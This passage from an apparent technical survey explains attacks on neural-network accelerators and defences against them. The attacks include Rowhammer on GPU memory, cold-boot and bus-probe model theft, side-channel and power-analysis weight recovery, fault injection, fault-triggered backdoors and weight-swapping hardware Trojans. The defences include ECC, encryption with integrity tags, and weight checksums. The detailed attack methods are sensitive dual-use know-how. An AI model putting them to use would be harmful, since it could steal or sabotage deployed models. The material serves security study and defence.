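| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | weights |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | page directory |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | page tables, then compiled code |
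| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | page tables |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | page tables |

The most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000, had 377,552 flips per gigabyte, or about 45 per million bits. That is above the median of 33 per million for the processor memory modules in the previous section. Earlier attacks on graphics memory were weaker, which explains much of why it had seemed far more resistant than processor memory.

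The number of flippable cells also affects how easily an attacker could flip chosen weight bits. With 114,488 flippable cells per gigabyte and data placed in steps of 256 bytes, about 56 of those cells would line up with any chosen bit of the model, though some would flip in the wrong direction. Making 13 chosen flips would still be much harder, because several cells have to match at the same time.

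With so many flips, some fall close together. Across the four cards, GPUThor found 387 pairs and two groups of three, each within a single 16-byte block, which Nvidia's ECC appears to protect as a unit. The ECC is a SECDED code, so it can detect the pairs but not correct them. If three bits in a block are wrong, the code can treat them as a single error and change a bit that was correct.

Lin and colleagues could test this with ECC enabled only on their own RTX A6000, because the cloud provider of the other cards did not let them change the setting. In four banks they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the card until a reset. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, the machine is unavailable about 23% of the time, so an attacker who cannot alter a model may still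 take it offline repeatedly.

The silent error let the attacker gain administrator access to the host, even with the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors did too, but only with the IOMMU off. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, which gave the attacker's program time to use the corrupted page table.

ECC still made the attack much slower. Preparation took four days with ECC on, whereas taking over the same card with ECC off took about a minute, including the search for a suitable flip. The evidence for silent corruption comes from a single event on one card. ECC alone can't guarantee safety, but these results are a poor reason to switch it off.

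### How far these results apply to TPUs

All of these experiments used CPUs or Nvidia GPUs rather than TPUs or Eyeriss-style chips, so the flip counts provide little direct evidence about the latter.

The first TPU's Weight Memory is DDR3, which typically refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds. Reading one tile of weights takes 1.9 microseconds, so a program that only read tiles could read roughly 33,000 between refreshes. If each read activated a given row once, this would be about a quarter of the 139,000 activations that researchers first found could flip bits in DDR3. The margin is not very reassuring, because bits in other chips may flip after fewer activations and shorter reads might be possible. Weight Memory also has ECC.

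Current TPUs use HBM, as do most data-centre GPUs. Because software manages a TPU's on-chip memory, an attacker might not have to bypass a cache, as the GPU attackers did. But if a customer has a whole chip, no other customer's data can share its memory banks. Lin and colleagues make the same point about Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which gives each protected virtual machine one or more entire GPUs. Exclusive use of a chip does not help if the customer's own software includes a malicious program.

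### Is memory inside the package safer?

The package keeps probes away from HBM's wires, and HBM has also done well in public Rowhammer tests so far. GPUHammer found no flips in four banks of an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which uses HBM2.

These results do not show that the cells are immune. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100's cells may need more activations to flip, that its refresh defence may work differently, or that ECC circuits inside the memory chips may have corrected the flips before anyone could see them. If ECC did correct them, two or more flips in the same protected block could still corrupt data.

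GPUHammer also cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations. GPUThor activated a chosen row up to 110,000 times per refresh period on GDDR6 cards. If an attacker could reach even a fifth of that rate on HBM, the main barriers would be the refresh defences and ECC, not the number of activations.

The negative tests were also small. The A30 test covered one gigabyte of memory and used an attack designed for another type of DRAM. The RTX A6000 shows the risk of relying on such results. In 2025 the best public attack found eight bit flips in four banks of this card, and by November 2026 GPUThor had found 57,247 in the same number of banks. Nvidia treats newer hardware as possibly affected. According to Lin and colleagues, its security notice on Rowhammer includes the Hopper and Blackwell generations, whose data-centre models use HBM.

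It is therefore reasonable to trust the package against someone with a probe, but not yet against malicious software.

### Copying a model from memory or a bus

An attacker with physical access may not need Rowhammer. DRAM keeps some of its contents for a short time without power, and for longer when it is cold. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker chills the memory, restarts the machine with other software, and copies the data that remains.

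In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) copied a model run on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator that plugs into a host such as a Raspberry Pi. They attacked the Raspberry Pi, which loads the model into its own memory before sending it to the stick. They recovered the complete architecture, and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%. The copied model lost at most 0.5% accuracy. Intel's model encryption did not prevent the attack.

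At that error rate, about 29 of the example layer's 73,728 weights would be wrong, which a network can usually tolerate. At the higher error rates of other cold-boot methods, the accuracy loss reached 70%, and repairing the damaged model required retraining it.

The first TPU's host also holds the model before the driver sends it to the card, so the host's memory would be a natural target for the same method. HBM is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't easily move it to another machine. They would have to restart the accelerator itself with software that reads the memory before anything clears it.

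A model is also exposed on its way to the accelerator. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recorded the unencrypted PCIe traffic between a host and a GPU and used it to rebuild complete models with the original weights. The first TPU also connects to its host over PCIe. A probe on that link would have to be in place when the driver loads the model, because later requests carry only inputs, outputs and instructions. A probe on the wires between Weight Memory and the chip could start recording at any time, because the TPU rereads the weights for every batch.

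A device on those wires could also change weights as they pass. The copy in DRAM would remain correct, so each change would last only until the TPU next loaded that tile. This tampering would be hard to trace because reading the DRAM afterwards would not reveal it.

### What addresses and timing reveal

Encrypting the weights hides their values but not necessarily the memory traffic. Someone watching the bus may still see which addresses the chip accesses, when it accesses them, and whether it reads or writes. *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) showed that this information is enough to infer much of a network's structure.

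The attacker first finds where each layer begins. An accelerator that keeps feature maps in DRAM writes each layer's output there and reads it back as the next layer's input, so a new layer has begun when the chip starts reading addresses it has just written. This read-after-write pattern also distinguishes feature maps from weights, because during inference the chip writes each feature map before reading it but only reads the weights.

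The amounts of data then reveal the layer's shape. Suppose an observer sees the worked layer on a chip that stores one byte per value, without compression. The traffic covers 50,176 bytes of input, 73,728 bytes of weights and 100,352 bytes of output. With C input channels, M output channels, a square image H pixels wide and a square filter R pixels wide, this gives three equations:

```
C × H × H      =  50,176
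C × M × R × R  =  73,728
M × H × H      = 100,352
```

They assume that the input and output have the same height and width, as in many layers. Dividing the third equation by the first gives M = 2C, and substituting this into the second gives C × R = 192. Most filters have an odd width, and of the odd widths from 1 to 11, only 1 and 3 make C a whole number. A width of 1 would make the image 16.2 pixels wide, which is impossible. A width of 3 gives the correct values, C = 64, M = 128 and H = 28.

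For real layers, more than one possibility can remain because the observer does not know the stride or padding. The next layer rules out some of them, since its input has to match this layer's output. Running time also helps because it depends on the number of multiplications (here 100,352 × 576, or about 58 million), which may differ greatly between two layers that move the same amount of data.

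Memory traffic can also leak information about the weights. Some accelerators save bandwidth by not writing zeros to DRAM, so an attacker can count the writes to learn how many outputs are zero. Hua and colleagues considered an attacker who can also choose the inputs. If an output depends on only one non-zero input x, its value before ReLU is w × x + b. As x changes, the output switches between zero and positive at x = −b/w. An attacker who finds that point learns the ratio of the weight to the bias, but not either value alone.

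How much leaks depends on where a design keeps its data. Eyeriss writes feature maps to DRAM between layers, so an attacker can see the read-after-write pattern, although compression hides the maps' exact size. The schedule is also partly visible, because in the eight-pass example from the section on Eyeriss, the chip reads the same weights from DRAM again when it moves on to the next two images. Weerasena and Mishra used such reuse patterns to recover the structures of LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-16 in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-Based Inference Accelerators* (2024).

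The first TPU leaks less through its DRAM because its feature maps stay on the chip. An observer at Weight Memory would see only the weight tiles, three for the worked layer if it uses the packed mapping. With one image, the array waits for the DRAM, so the time between tiles depends only on memory speed. With two images, the array is slower than the DRAM, so the time between tiles reveals how many input rows the array processes with each one.

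Knowing a network's structure is much less valuable than having its weights, but it can help with other attacks. CoarseHammer, described in the previous section, requires the architecture but no weight values, so encryption that leaves addresses visible could reveal much of the information such an attack needs. The attacker would still have to find a way to flip bits, since watching the bus does not by itself let them run a program on the victim's machine.

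## Attacks on on-chip buffers and on the chip's design

Once weights and activations are on the accelerator die, a probe on the memory bus cannot reach them, and Rowhammer does not work on SRAM or registers. An attacker can still disturb the chip while it runs, infer its data from its power use or electromagnetic radiation, or alter its circuits before it reaches its owner. The first two attacks usually require physical access, so they mainly threaten devices outside data centres, such as cameras, cars and USB accelerators.

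### How faults get into a running chip

At every clock tick, a register stores whatever value has reached its input. If the tick comes early, or a dip in voltage slows the circuits, a multiplier or adder may not have finished, and the register stores a wrong result. Attackers cause these errors with clock and voltage glitches. A laser or an electromagnetic pulse instead creates stray currents in one part of the chip, which can also flip bits already stored there.

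| Method | What it mainly disturbs | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | a few bits or one operation | opened package, laboratory equipment | cost and preparation |
| Electromagnetic pulse | memory and logic near the coil | close to the package | hard to predict what changes |
| Voltage glitch | slow calculations | power supply, or a shared FPGA | can hit many circuits at once |
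| Clock glitch | slow calculations | control of the clock | needs knowledge of the design |

On a systolic array, even a one-cycle glitch could corrupt many outputs. During the first tile of the worked layer, 256 × 128 = 32,768 PEs are busy once the array is full, and each adds to the partial sum of a different output. If all of them stored a wrong sum in the same cycle, about a third of the layer's 100,352 outputs would be wrong. A mild glitch would affect only the PEs with the slowest calculations at that moment. The weights in use would probably be unchanged, because their registers load nothing new during the pass.

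*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews three earlier clock-glitch attacks on FPGA accelerators. Liu et al. (2020) corrupted the multiply-and-add units during convolution layers. Ordonez and Yang (2024) exploited the fixed order in which a fully connected layer does its calculations, and could steer the network towards several classes. Malik et al. (2025) glitched the circuit that picks the highest score, so it skipped the correct class. According to Hommes and colleagues, all three attacks rely on the attacker knowing the hardware design and being able to modify its internal clock, which few attackers could do on a finished product.

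Most laser experiments in the same review used microcontrollers, which run a network as ordinary software. In one such experiment, the attackers needed 5 to 15 faults to change the network's answer, and the attack worked less well on larger networks. A 2026 comparison of four number formats under electromagnetic pulses found 8-bit integers more resistant to a single fault than floating point, as the bit-flip arithmetic in the earlier sections suggests.

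### Electromagnetic pulses on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2

*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) provides the best evidence from a commercial accelerator. The Neural Compute Stick 2 is the USB accelerator from the DeepFreeze attack in the previous section. Its chip has sixteen vector processors instead of a systolic array, and it stores activations and partial results in on-chip memory.

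The researchers removed the casing, placed a small coil close to the chip and fired one pulse per trial. The pulse came either about a second after the network started processing a set of 512 images or about a second before, when the model was loaded but idle. Each row of the table gives the results of 256 trials at one of the chip's two most sensitive spots.

| Network | Timing of the pulse | No effect | Small change | Collapse | Hang |
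|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | while running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | while running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | while running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | while idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | while idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | while idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

In a collapse, accuracy fell from 71–78% to below 5%. The host still received answers, with no error message, and accuracy stayed low until the researchers reloaded the model, which restored it every time. A hang is less dangerous because the host detects that the device has stopped responding.

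Pulses fired at the idle device caused collapses in 18% to 29% of trials, so they must have damaged something in storage. A model can therefore pass a check when it is loaded and be corrupted before its first use. Vulnerable spots seem to be rare, though. When the researchers fired at 2,750 random positions on the idle device, only three pulses caused a clear collapse.

Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulses had damaged the weights, the compiled instructions, or settings such as scale factors and buffer addresses. They recorded the full output of 22 collapses on ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the scores reached the limits of the number format and the network gave every image the same answer. Either a very large weight or a wrong scale factor could explain this. In the other ten, the scores stayed in their normal range, but the network favoured a small set of classes.

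The study tested one device and had no control run without pulses, so the exact rates may not hold for other sticks. The timing also varied by milliseconds, too much to target a particular layer. An attacker with this equipment could disable the network without warning but could not choose which wrong answers it gave.

### A backdoor that a fault triggers

Hommes and colleagues get around this lack of control by preparing the model in advance. The attacker first experiments on a copy of the device to find a fault that reliably changes one byte of a feature map to a known value, such as 127. The attacker then plants a backdoor that responds to that value in that position, so the model works normally until a fault produces the byte. The attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the trained weights so that a few large ones carry the value through the later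 layers to the score of the chosen class.

The team tested this on small image networks running on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. When they targeted convolution layers, electromagnetic pulses produced the intended byte in 6% to 20% of attempts, and voltage glitches produced it in nearly all attempts. Whenever the byte appeared, the network gave the attacker's answer. The same one-byte fault did not noticeably affect the performance of an unprepared network.

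The backdoor is hard to find because most detection methods look for a suspicious pattern in the input image, which this attack leaves unaltered. The researchers tested four such methods. With an ordinary trigger in the image, all four found the backdoor on MNIST (handwritten digits), and three found it on CIFAR-10. With the trigger in the second convolution layer, one method found it on MNIST and none did on CIFAR-10.

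This attack is demanding because the attacker has to tamper with the model before deployment and then be near the device whenever they want a wrong answer. The experiments were also easier than attacking an accelerator would be, because a microcontroller runs its instructions one after another and the test program signaled when the target layer began. On a systolic array, a disturbance would probably hit several PEs at once, making it harder to set one byte to an exact value without changing anything else.

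### Why shared FPGAs allow remote attacks

Customers of a cloud FPGA can load their own circuits. If the provider puts two customers on the same chip, their circuits are logically separate but share a power supply. An attacker can therefore cause a voltage glitch without physical access by loading a circuit that switches many elements at once. This lowers the voltage for the neighbouring circuit too, and that circuit's slowest calculations may then fail. RAM-Jam, a 2019 attack by Alam, Tajik and colleagues, used collisions in an FPGA's memory to cause voltage and temperature faults remotely.

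The shared supply also lets an attacker record how much power the neighbour is using. Circuits run slightly slower when the voltage drops, so a customer can build a sensor that detects these drops by timing its own signals. An attacker can then do the power analysis described below without an oscilloscope next to the chip.

TPU customers can load programs but not circuits, so they could not build the sensor or the circuit that causes the disturbance. An FPGA provider can largely avoid the problem by giving each customer a whole chip.

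### Reading weights from power use

Encryption can protect weights in memory and on the bus, but the chip has to decrypt them before multiplying. *Model Reverse-Engineering Attack against Systolic-Array-Based DNN Accelerator Using Correlation Power Analysis* (Yoshida, Shiozaki and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can recover the decrypted weights. The attack assumes that the attacker owns the device, can feed it any input, and knows the designs of both the accelerator and the network. The attacker does not need to see the network's outputs.

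Attackers can use correlation power analysis to infer a weight from measurements of the chip's power use. A register uses power when its bits change. In a PE, the number of bits that change in the partial-sum register depends on the input, which the attacker knows, and on the unknown weight. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates how many bits would change for each of thousands of random inputs, then compares these predictions with the measured power. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the weight.

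The attacker has to know the dataflow to make the predictions. In the worked example's layer on a weight-stationary array, the example weight is first used in cycle 119 of the second tile's pass, so earlier power readings in that pass contain no information about it. The partial sum that reaches its PE already includes products of the 109 weights above it, so the attacker has to recover those first, working down the column. In an output-stationary array, one PE receives the weights of a column one after another, and the attacker recovers them in the order they arrive.

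The first weight in each sequence is the hardest. Suppose the input is 5 and the attacker is comparing four possible weights:

| Possible weight | Product | Bits that change if the register held 0 | Bits that change if the register held 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 55 | 5 | 3 |
| 22 | 110 | 5 | 6 |
| 44 | 220 | 5 | 5 |
| 88 | 440 | 5 | 4 |

Doubling a binary number only shifts its bits, so when the register starts at zero, the predicted power use is the same for all four weights. The predictions differ once the register holds an earlier product. Yoshida and colleagues therefore keep several candidates for the first weight, continue the analysis with each, and choose the sequence that fits best at the end. They call this method chain CPA.

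Yoshida and colleagues built two 3 × 3 arrays on an FPGA, with 8-bit weights. On the output-stationary array, chain CPA recovered all nine weights from 20,000 power recordings. On the TPU-type array, 50,000 recordings gave six weights exactly and narrowed the other three to two possibilities each. They point out that a real attacker would not know which results were correct. The attacker could load the recovered weights into a second device and compare its outputs with the target's, but at the time nobody had shown how to confirm individual weights this way.

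### Interference in larger arrays

Nine PEs are a very small array, and in the layer in the worked example, the power signals of up to 32,768 PEs overlap. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (Li, Tiwari and Orshansky, 2021) tested how much this parallelism protects the weights. Recovering the three weights in a single column of PEs took 20,000 power recordings. With three columns side by side, ordinary power analysis recovered the weights of only one, even with 460,000 recordings.

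In a weight-stationary array, each input moves to the right and affects PEs in several columns during the same cycle. The columns' power use then rises and falls together, and the attacker cannot tell which column caused a change. Random noise was not the main reason the attack failed on two columns, because it failed on the same two in a noise-free simulation.

The researchers overcame this with a second, identical device whose weights they could set. They first recovered the column farthest from the inputs, which was the easiest, and loaded its weights into the second device. They then subtracted that device's power use from the original recordings, which made the next column readable, and repeated the process for the remaining columns. This recovered all nine weights with 40,000 recordings of the target.

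Each column after the first requires a new set of recordings from the second device, one for every recording of the target. A 128-column tile of the example layer would need 127 sets of 40,000, or about 5 million recordings, even if the larger array added no noise, and the layer has three such tiles. The test array also ran at 1.5 MHz, compared with 700 MHz for the first TPU, because the oscilloscope could not keep up with a faster clock.

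The array reuses its weights, which helps the attacker because one image provides up to 784 readings of each weight in this layer. Both teams expect a fine electromagnetic probe to do better than a power measurement because it can pick up the signals from one part of the array, but neither tested this. Yoshida and colleagues, without using a second device, got further than Li and colleagues did on an array of the same size and type, so the result seems to depend on details of the circuit and measurement as well as on the dataflow.

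### Commercial edge accelerators

Attacks on commercial chips have been much better at recovering a network's structure than its weights. The Edge TPU is a small Google accelerator for devices such as cameras, and its internal design is secret. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) removed the fan and heat sink from an Edge TPU board and recorded the chip's electromagnetic radiation during inference. From these recordings they recovered the type and settings of every layer, including the number and size of the filters, with 99.91% accuracy. Their tests included large networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception V3.

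The attack identifies one layer at a time. The attacker runs possible versions of the layer on the same device, compares their signals with the recording of the target, and keeps the best match. If each layer had 1,000 possible settings, a 50-layer network would require 50,000 comparisons, whereas testing complete networks would require 1,000^50. The attacker must be able to run other models on the device, as its owner can, so being near it is not enough. NC State reports that its researchers disclosed the weakness to Google.

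TPUXtract does not recover weights, but it lists earlier attacks that did. One recovered the weights of a network's first two layers from an AMD accelerator, and another recovered a few one-bit weights from the Neural Compute Stick 2. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), the same group's follow-up on defending the Edge TPU, adds that an Nvidia Jetson board leaked parameters of EfficientNet, a widely used image network. To measure leakage from the Edge TPU, it tests statistically whether the chip's signals depend on its data. A positive result is evidence of leakage, but it does not show that anyone has extracted the weights.

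Inputs can leak as well. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used an Edge TPU's electromagnetic signals and a generative neural network to reconstruct images the chip was processing. For a device that handles faces or medical scans, leaked inputs may matter more than a stolen model.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan has a trigger, which activates it, and a payload, which does the damage. Some early Trojans for accelerators changed the circuits that compute a layer. Clements and Lao (2018), for example, added selector logic or altered the internal structure of an operation. These designs assume that the attacker already knows the model, but companies usually make an accelerator before users train the networks that will run on it. Later designs deal with this problem in different ways.

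**A Trojan in the memory controller.** *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who supplies only the memory controller, the circuit through which data moves to and from DRAM, and who knows nothing about the model. The Trojan uses the pattern of reads and writes to find the input image, which makes up less than 1% of the data the chip reads.

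Many image networks end with a fully connected layer, which reads many weights and writes few results. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs reads about 4,100 values for each one it writes, while the convolution layer in the worked example reads only 1.2. When the ratio of reads to writes suddenly drops by a factor of thousands, one image is finished and the next is about to arrive.

The Trojan then checks whether the new image contains the trigger, a fractal pattern that repeats at different sizes. It compares small pieces of the image with one another and counts how many are alike. This test still works if the image is noisy, rotated or cropped. If the Trojan finds the pattern, it can set randomly chosen values in the feature maps to zero as the chip writes them to DRAM, which makes the answers wrong. It can instead add a patch to the input image that pushes the network towards a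 chosen answer, because storing a complete replacement image would take too much chip area.

In simulations, this method of finding the image also worked for a TPU configuration. But the first TPU as Google built it would be a poor target, because the controller for its Weight Memory handles only weights. Eyeriss and newer TPUs would be better targets for this kind of Trojan because they keep feature maps in off-chip memory.

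**A Trojan that swaps parameters.** *Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, describes a Trojan that swaps a network's parameters without changing the data in memory. They added it to a commercial Xilinx accelerator that runs on an FPGA. The Trojan sits in the load engine, which copies data from off-chip memory into 34 on-chip memory banks. Of these, 16 hold feature maps, 17 hold weights and one holds biases.

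The Trojan is inactive when the chip leaves the factory. Later, the attacker gets access to a device in use, copies its model, and works out a backdoor that changes very few weights. The attacker then programs the new values into the Trojan, along with the memory addresses of the weights they replace. Whenever the load engine reads from one of those addresses, the Trojan substitutes the new values for the selected 16-byte lines.

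The test used a network that recognises traffic signs. The Trojan replaced 30 of the roughly 44,000 weights in the last layer. The network then misclassified stop signs as "right of way" in 78% of cases when a trigger covered 6.25% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the original 8-bit model.

Quantisation limited the choice of backdoor. Before quantisation, two large weight changes were enough for a 90% success rate. But a layer's largest weight helps set its scale, so after conversion to 8 bits the two changes altered almost every weight in the layer. The Trojan could not store that many changes, so the researchers had to use a larger number of small changes instead.

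| | Memory-controller Trojan | Parameter-swapping Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Who inserts it | supplier of the memory controller | designer, supplier or manufacturer |
| Knowledge of the model | none | a full copy, obtained after deployment |
| What activates the circuit | a fractal pattern in an input image | reads from chosen memory addresses |
| Payload | zeros in feature maps, or a patch on the image | replaces 30 weights, which adds a backdoor |
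| Hardware cost | 0.0002% to 0.0006% of the accelerator's area | 0.24% more circuitry, no extra running time |

The two overheads are not directly comparable, since one is a share of chip area and the other a share of FPGA circuits. The second also excludes the hidden mechanism that a Trojan in an ordinary chip would need to receive the new values, because Warnecke and colleagues loaded them by reprogramming the FPGA.

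Checking the off-chip weights would not reveal the parameter-swapping Trojan because those weights are correct, so the DRAM checksum and error-correction bits match. The wrong values exist only in the on-chip memory, after the check and just before the multiplication. Reloading the model fixed every collapse on the Neural Compute Stick 2, but it would not help here because the Trojan supplies the wrong values again at every load. Testing the chip with ordinary images would show normal accuracy.

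The Trojan works only if the weights are stored at the addresses it targets. If an update moved the model in memory, the Trojan would miss the weights, and a different model stored at the same addresses would presumably receive a few wrong values. The owner would have a hard time finding the Trojan circuit. According to Warnecke and colleagues, the owner would have to photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct its circuits, and then recognise a small malicious part in an unfamiliar design.

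## Protecting each memory location

A check on stored data compares the data with a reference computed earlier, such as a few check bits or a sum. It can catch only changes made after the system computes the reference and before it makes the comparison. ECC, for example, covers a weight from its arrival in DRAM until the chip reads it. ECC does not detect changes that a compromised driver makes before storing the weight, or corruption that a voltage glitch causes later in the array.

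### Error-correcting codes

A toy version of SECDED, the type of code in the first TPU's memory, shows how it corrects one wrong bit and detects two. It has four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The memory controller sets the check bits so that XORing the position numbers of all the 1s gives zero. (XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.) An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. On a read, the decoder repeats both calculations:

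| Positions that flipped | XOR of positions | Number of 1s | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | odd | flips bit 5 back, which is correct |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | even | reports an error it cannot correct |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 7 | odd | flips bit 7, leaving four wrong bits |

In the last case the four wrong bits form another valid word, so later reads find no error. This is probably how GPUThor silently corrupted a graphics card with ECC turned on.

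Real codes protect longer words, and SECDED usually adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, or 12.5% more storage, according to *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Designers can also interleave words so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. A particle that disturbs two neighbouring cells then causes one correctable error in each word. In the paper's comparison, two-way interleaving corrected all of these two-cell errors with 56% of the circuit area of a code that corrects two errors per word. Interleaving helps less against Rowhammer, because an attacker can look for flippable cells that share a word.

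ECC does not protect against a compromised driver or an attacker who controls a page table, because the memory controller computes valid check bits for any data it receives. ECC also leaves the data readable, so it does not stop anyone from copying a model.

### Encryption and integrity tags

An accelerator can keep a secret key on the chip and encrypt everything it writes to off-chip memory. The usual method, counter mode, uses the standard cipher AES:

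stored value = value XOR AES(key, address and version number)

An attacker without the key cannot predict the AES output. The version number increases with each write to an address, so the chip never encrypts two values there with the same AES output.

Encrypting weights by XORing them with AES output hides them but does not stop bit flips. Suppose the weight is 5, or 00000101, and the AES output is 10110010. The memory then stores 10110111. If Rowhammer flips the top bit, the chip decrypts 00110111 to 10000101, which is −123, the same wrong weight the flip would produce without encryption.

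To detect the change, the chip also stores an integrity tag, a short code that it computes from the key, the encrypted data, the address and the version number. An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid tag for altered data. Including the address stops an attacker from moving a valid block to another address. The version number is included to stop a replay, in which the attacker puts back an old block with its old tag. A replay could restore the weights of an earlier model that the owner had replaced because of a flaw.

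A general-purpose processor has too many version numbers to keep on the chip. If the processor stores them in DRAM, an attacker can restore an old version number along with the old data. Processors therefore protect the version numbers with a tree of further tags and keep only the tree's root on the chip, so one read can require several more. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Intel's SGX, which stores a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block. These version numbers alone add 11% to storage and memory traffic.

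### Cheaper counters for accelerators

An accelerator needs far fewer version numbers because it moves data in large blocks and in a predictable order. In MgX, all the weights share one version number, which changes only when the owner loads a new model. A feature map's version number combines the input number with the layer number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the chip can process 2^56 inputs before it needs a new key. The chip generates version numbers from a few on-chip counters, so it doesn't have to store them or maintain a tree.

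The tags stay in memory, but each can cover a larger block. Conventional protection would need 1,152 version numbers and 1,152 tags for the 73,728 bytes of weights in the worked example. With one 8-byte tag per kilobyte, MgX needs 72 tags, which take up 576 bytes, or 0.8% of the weights' size.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, applies this idea to a complete accelerator and simulates one about the size of the first TPU.

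| Inference results | MgX study | GuardNN study |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory traffic, conventional protection | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Extra memory traffic, new design | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Slowdown, conventional protection | 15% | 25% |
| Slowdown, new design | under 1% | about 5% |

The last figure is for the image network VGG-16. The text of *GuardNN* also gives an average of 1.05%, which looks like a misprint for a factor of 1.05. The researchers estimate that adding enough AES circuits to keep up with the first TPU's memory would increase the chip's area by 0.3% and its power use by 1.8%.

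*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also removes the tree, for accelerators built into the same chip as a processor. A newer design by Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) adjusts the size of the encrypted blocks according to the memory traffic.

Tags only detect changes, so an attacker who keeps causing bit flips can still force the system to stop or reload the model. MgX and GuardNN also assume that nobody can observe or disturb the inside of the chip, so they do not cover power analysis, glitches or hardware Trojans. They leave memory addresses visible and treat the network's structure as public.

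### Instructions, scale factors and page tables

A valid tag shows that data belongs at its address, but the program may have requested the wrong address. In MgX all the weights share a version number, so the chip would accept an intact tile from the wrong layer.

GuardNN closes this gap by computing a running hash (a short fingerprint) of the instructions it executes and their addresses. It also hashes the weights and the input, then signs the hashes together with the output. A user who knows which program should have run can then reject output from any other program. On a Gemmini-style accelerator, the instruction hash would also cover the scale factors, which are part of the instructions. Checking a program only when it loads would not be enough, since GPUBreach altered code that was already in GPU memory.

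On GuardNN's prototype, a small built-in processor took 4.8 milliseconds to produce each signature, which limits the prototype to about 200 signed answers a second. A service that handles more requests than that would need faster hardware or one signature per batch of answers.

GuardNN keeps private data secret even without these signatures, because none of its instructions can output that data unencrypted. A malicious host can still corrupt the results, but it cannot read the model.

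Page tables need a different check because tags use physical addresses. If an attacker redirects a program to another page, that page's own tag is still valid. Lee and colleagues describe how the hardware in processors with trusted execution compares each new address translation with a protected table of permitted ones, so a malicious operating system cannot redirect a program just by editing its page table. An IOMMU similarly limits an accelerator's access to host memory, though GPUBreach got around one by corrupting data that the driver trusted.

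### Checksums on weights entering the chip

A simpler approach is to check the weights as they arrive from memory. In 2021, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divided an 8-bit network's weights into groups and kept a two-bit signature of each group's sum in on-chip memory. If M is the sum, the bits are

floor(M / 256) mod 2 and floor(M / 128) mod 2

For a group with the weights 5, −20, 33 and 12, the sum is 30 and both signature bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of the 5 changes it to −123 and the sum to −98, so both signature bits become 1. Flipping the lowest bit of the 5 instead changes the sum to 29, and the signature stays the same. RADAR's design allows such flips to go undetected because search attacks nearly always flip top bits.

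An attacker could try to cancel the change by also flipping the top bit of the −20, which turns it into 108 and brings the sum back to 30. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory. The attacker then does not know which flips would cancel.

On ResNet-18, with 512 weights per group, the signatures took up 5.6 KB and the checks added 1.8% to the running time. In tests with various group sizes, RADAR detected about 96% of flips. It then sets every weight in an affected group to zero. After a ten-flip attack, this raised accuracy from 0.18% to 60.7% with groups of 512 weights, and to 66.3% with groups of 128, which needed about four times as many signatures. Accuracy before the attack was 69.8%.

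*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, November 2026) places a hardware checker between the weight memory and an 8 × 8 output-stationary array. It stores the check bits in the weights themselves, so they need no separate storage. In each block of 16 weights, the top seven bits of every weight make up 112 data bits, and the lowest bits of 14 of the weights hold 14 check bits. Storing the check bits this way changes no weight by more than one step. The chip scrambles the check bits with a secret sequence, so an attacker who changes a weight cannot simply recompute them.

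The checker caught all 70,192 single-bit flips in the tests, at every bit position, and the code is guaranteed to detect up to four flips among a block's 126 protected bits. The checker added 0.41% to the accelerator's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, with no delay. Accuracy did not change in a 1,000-image test. The same code with separate check bits would add 10.9% to the weight storage, or 8,064 bytes for the layer in the worked example.

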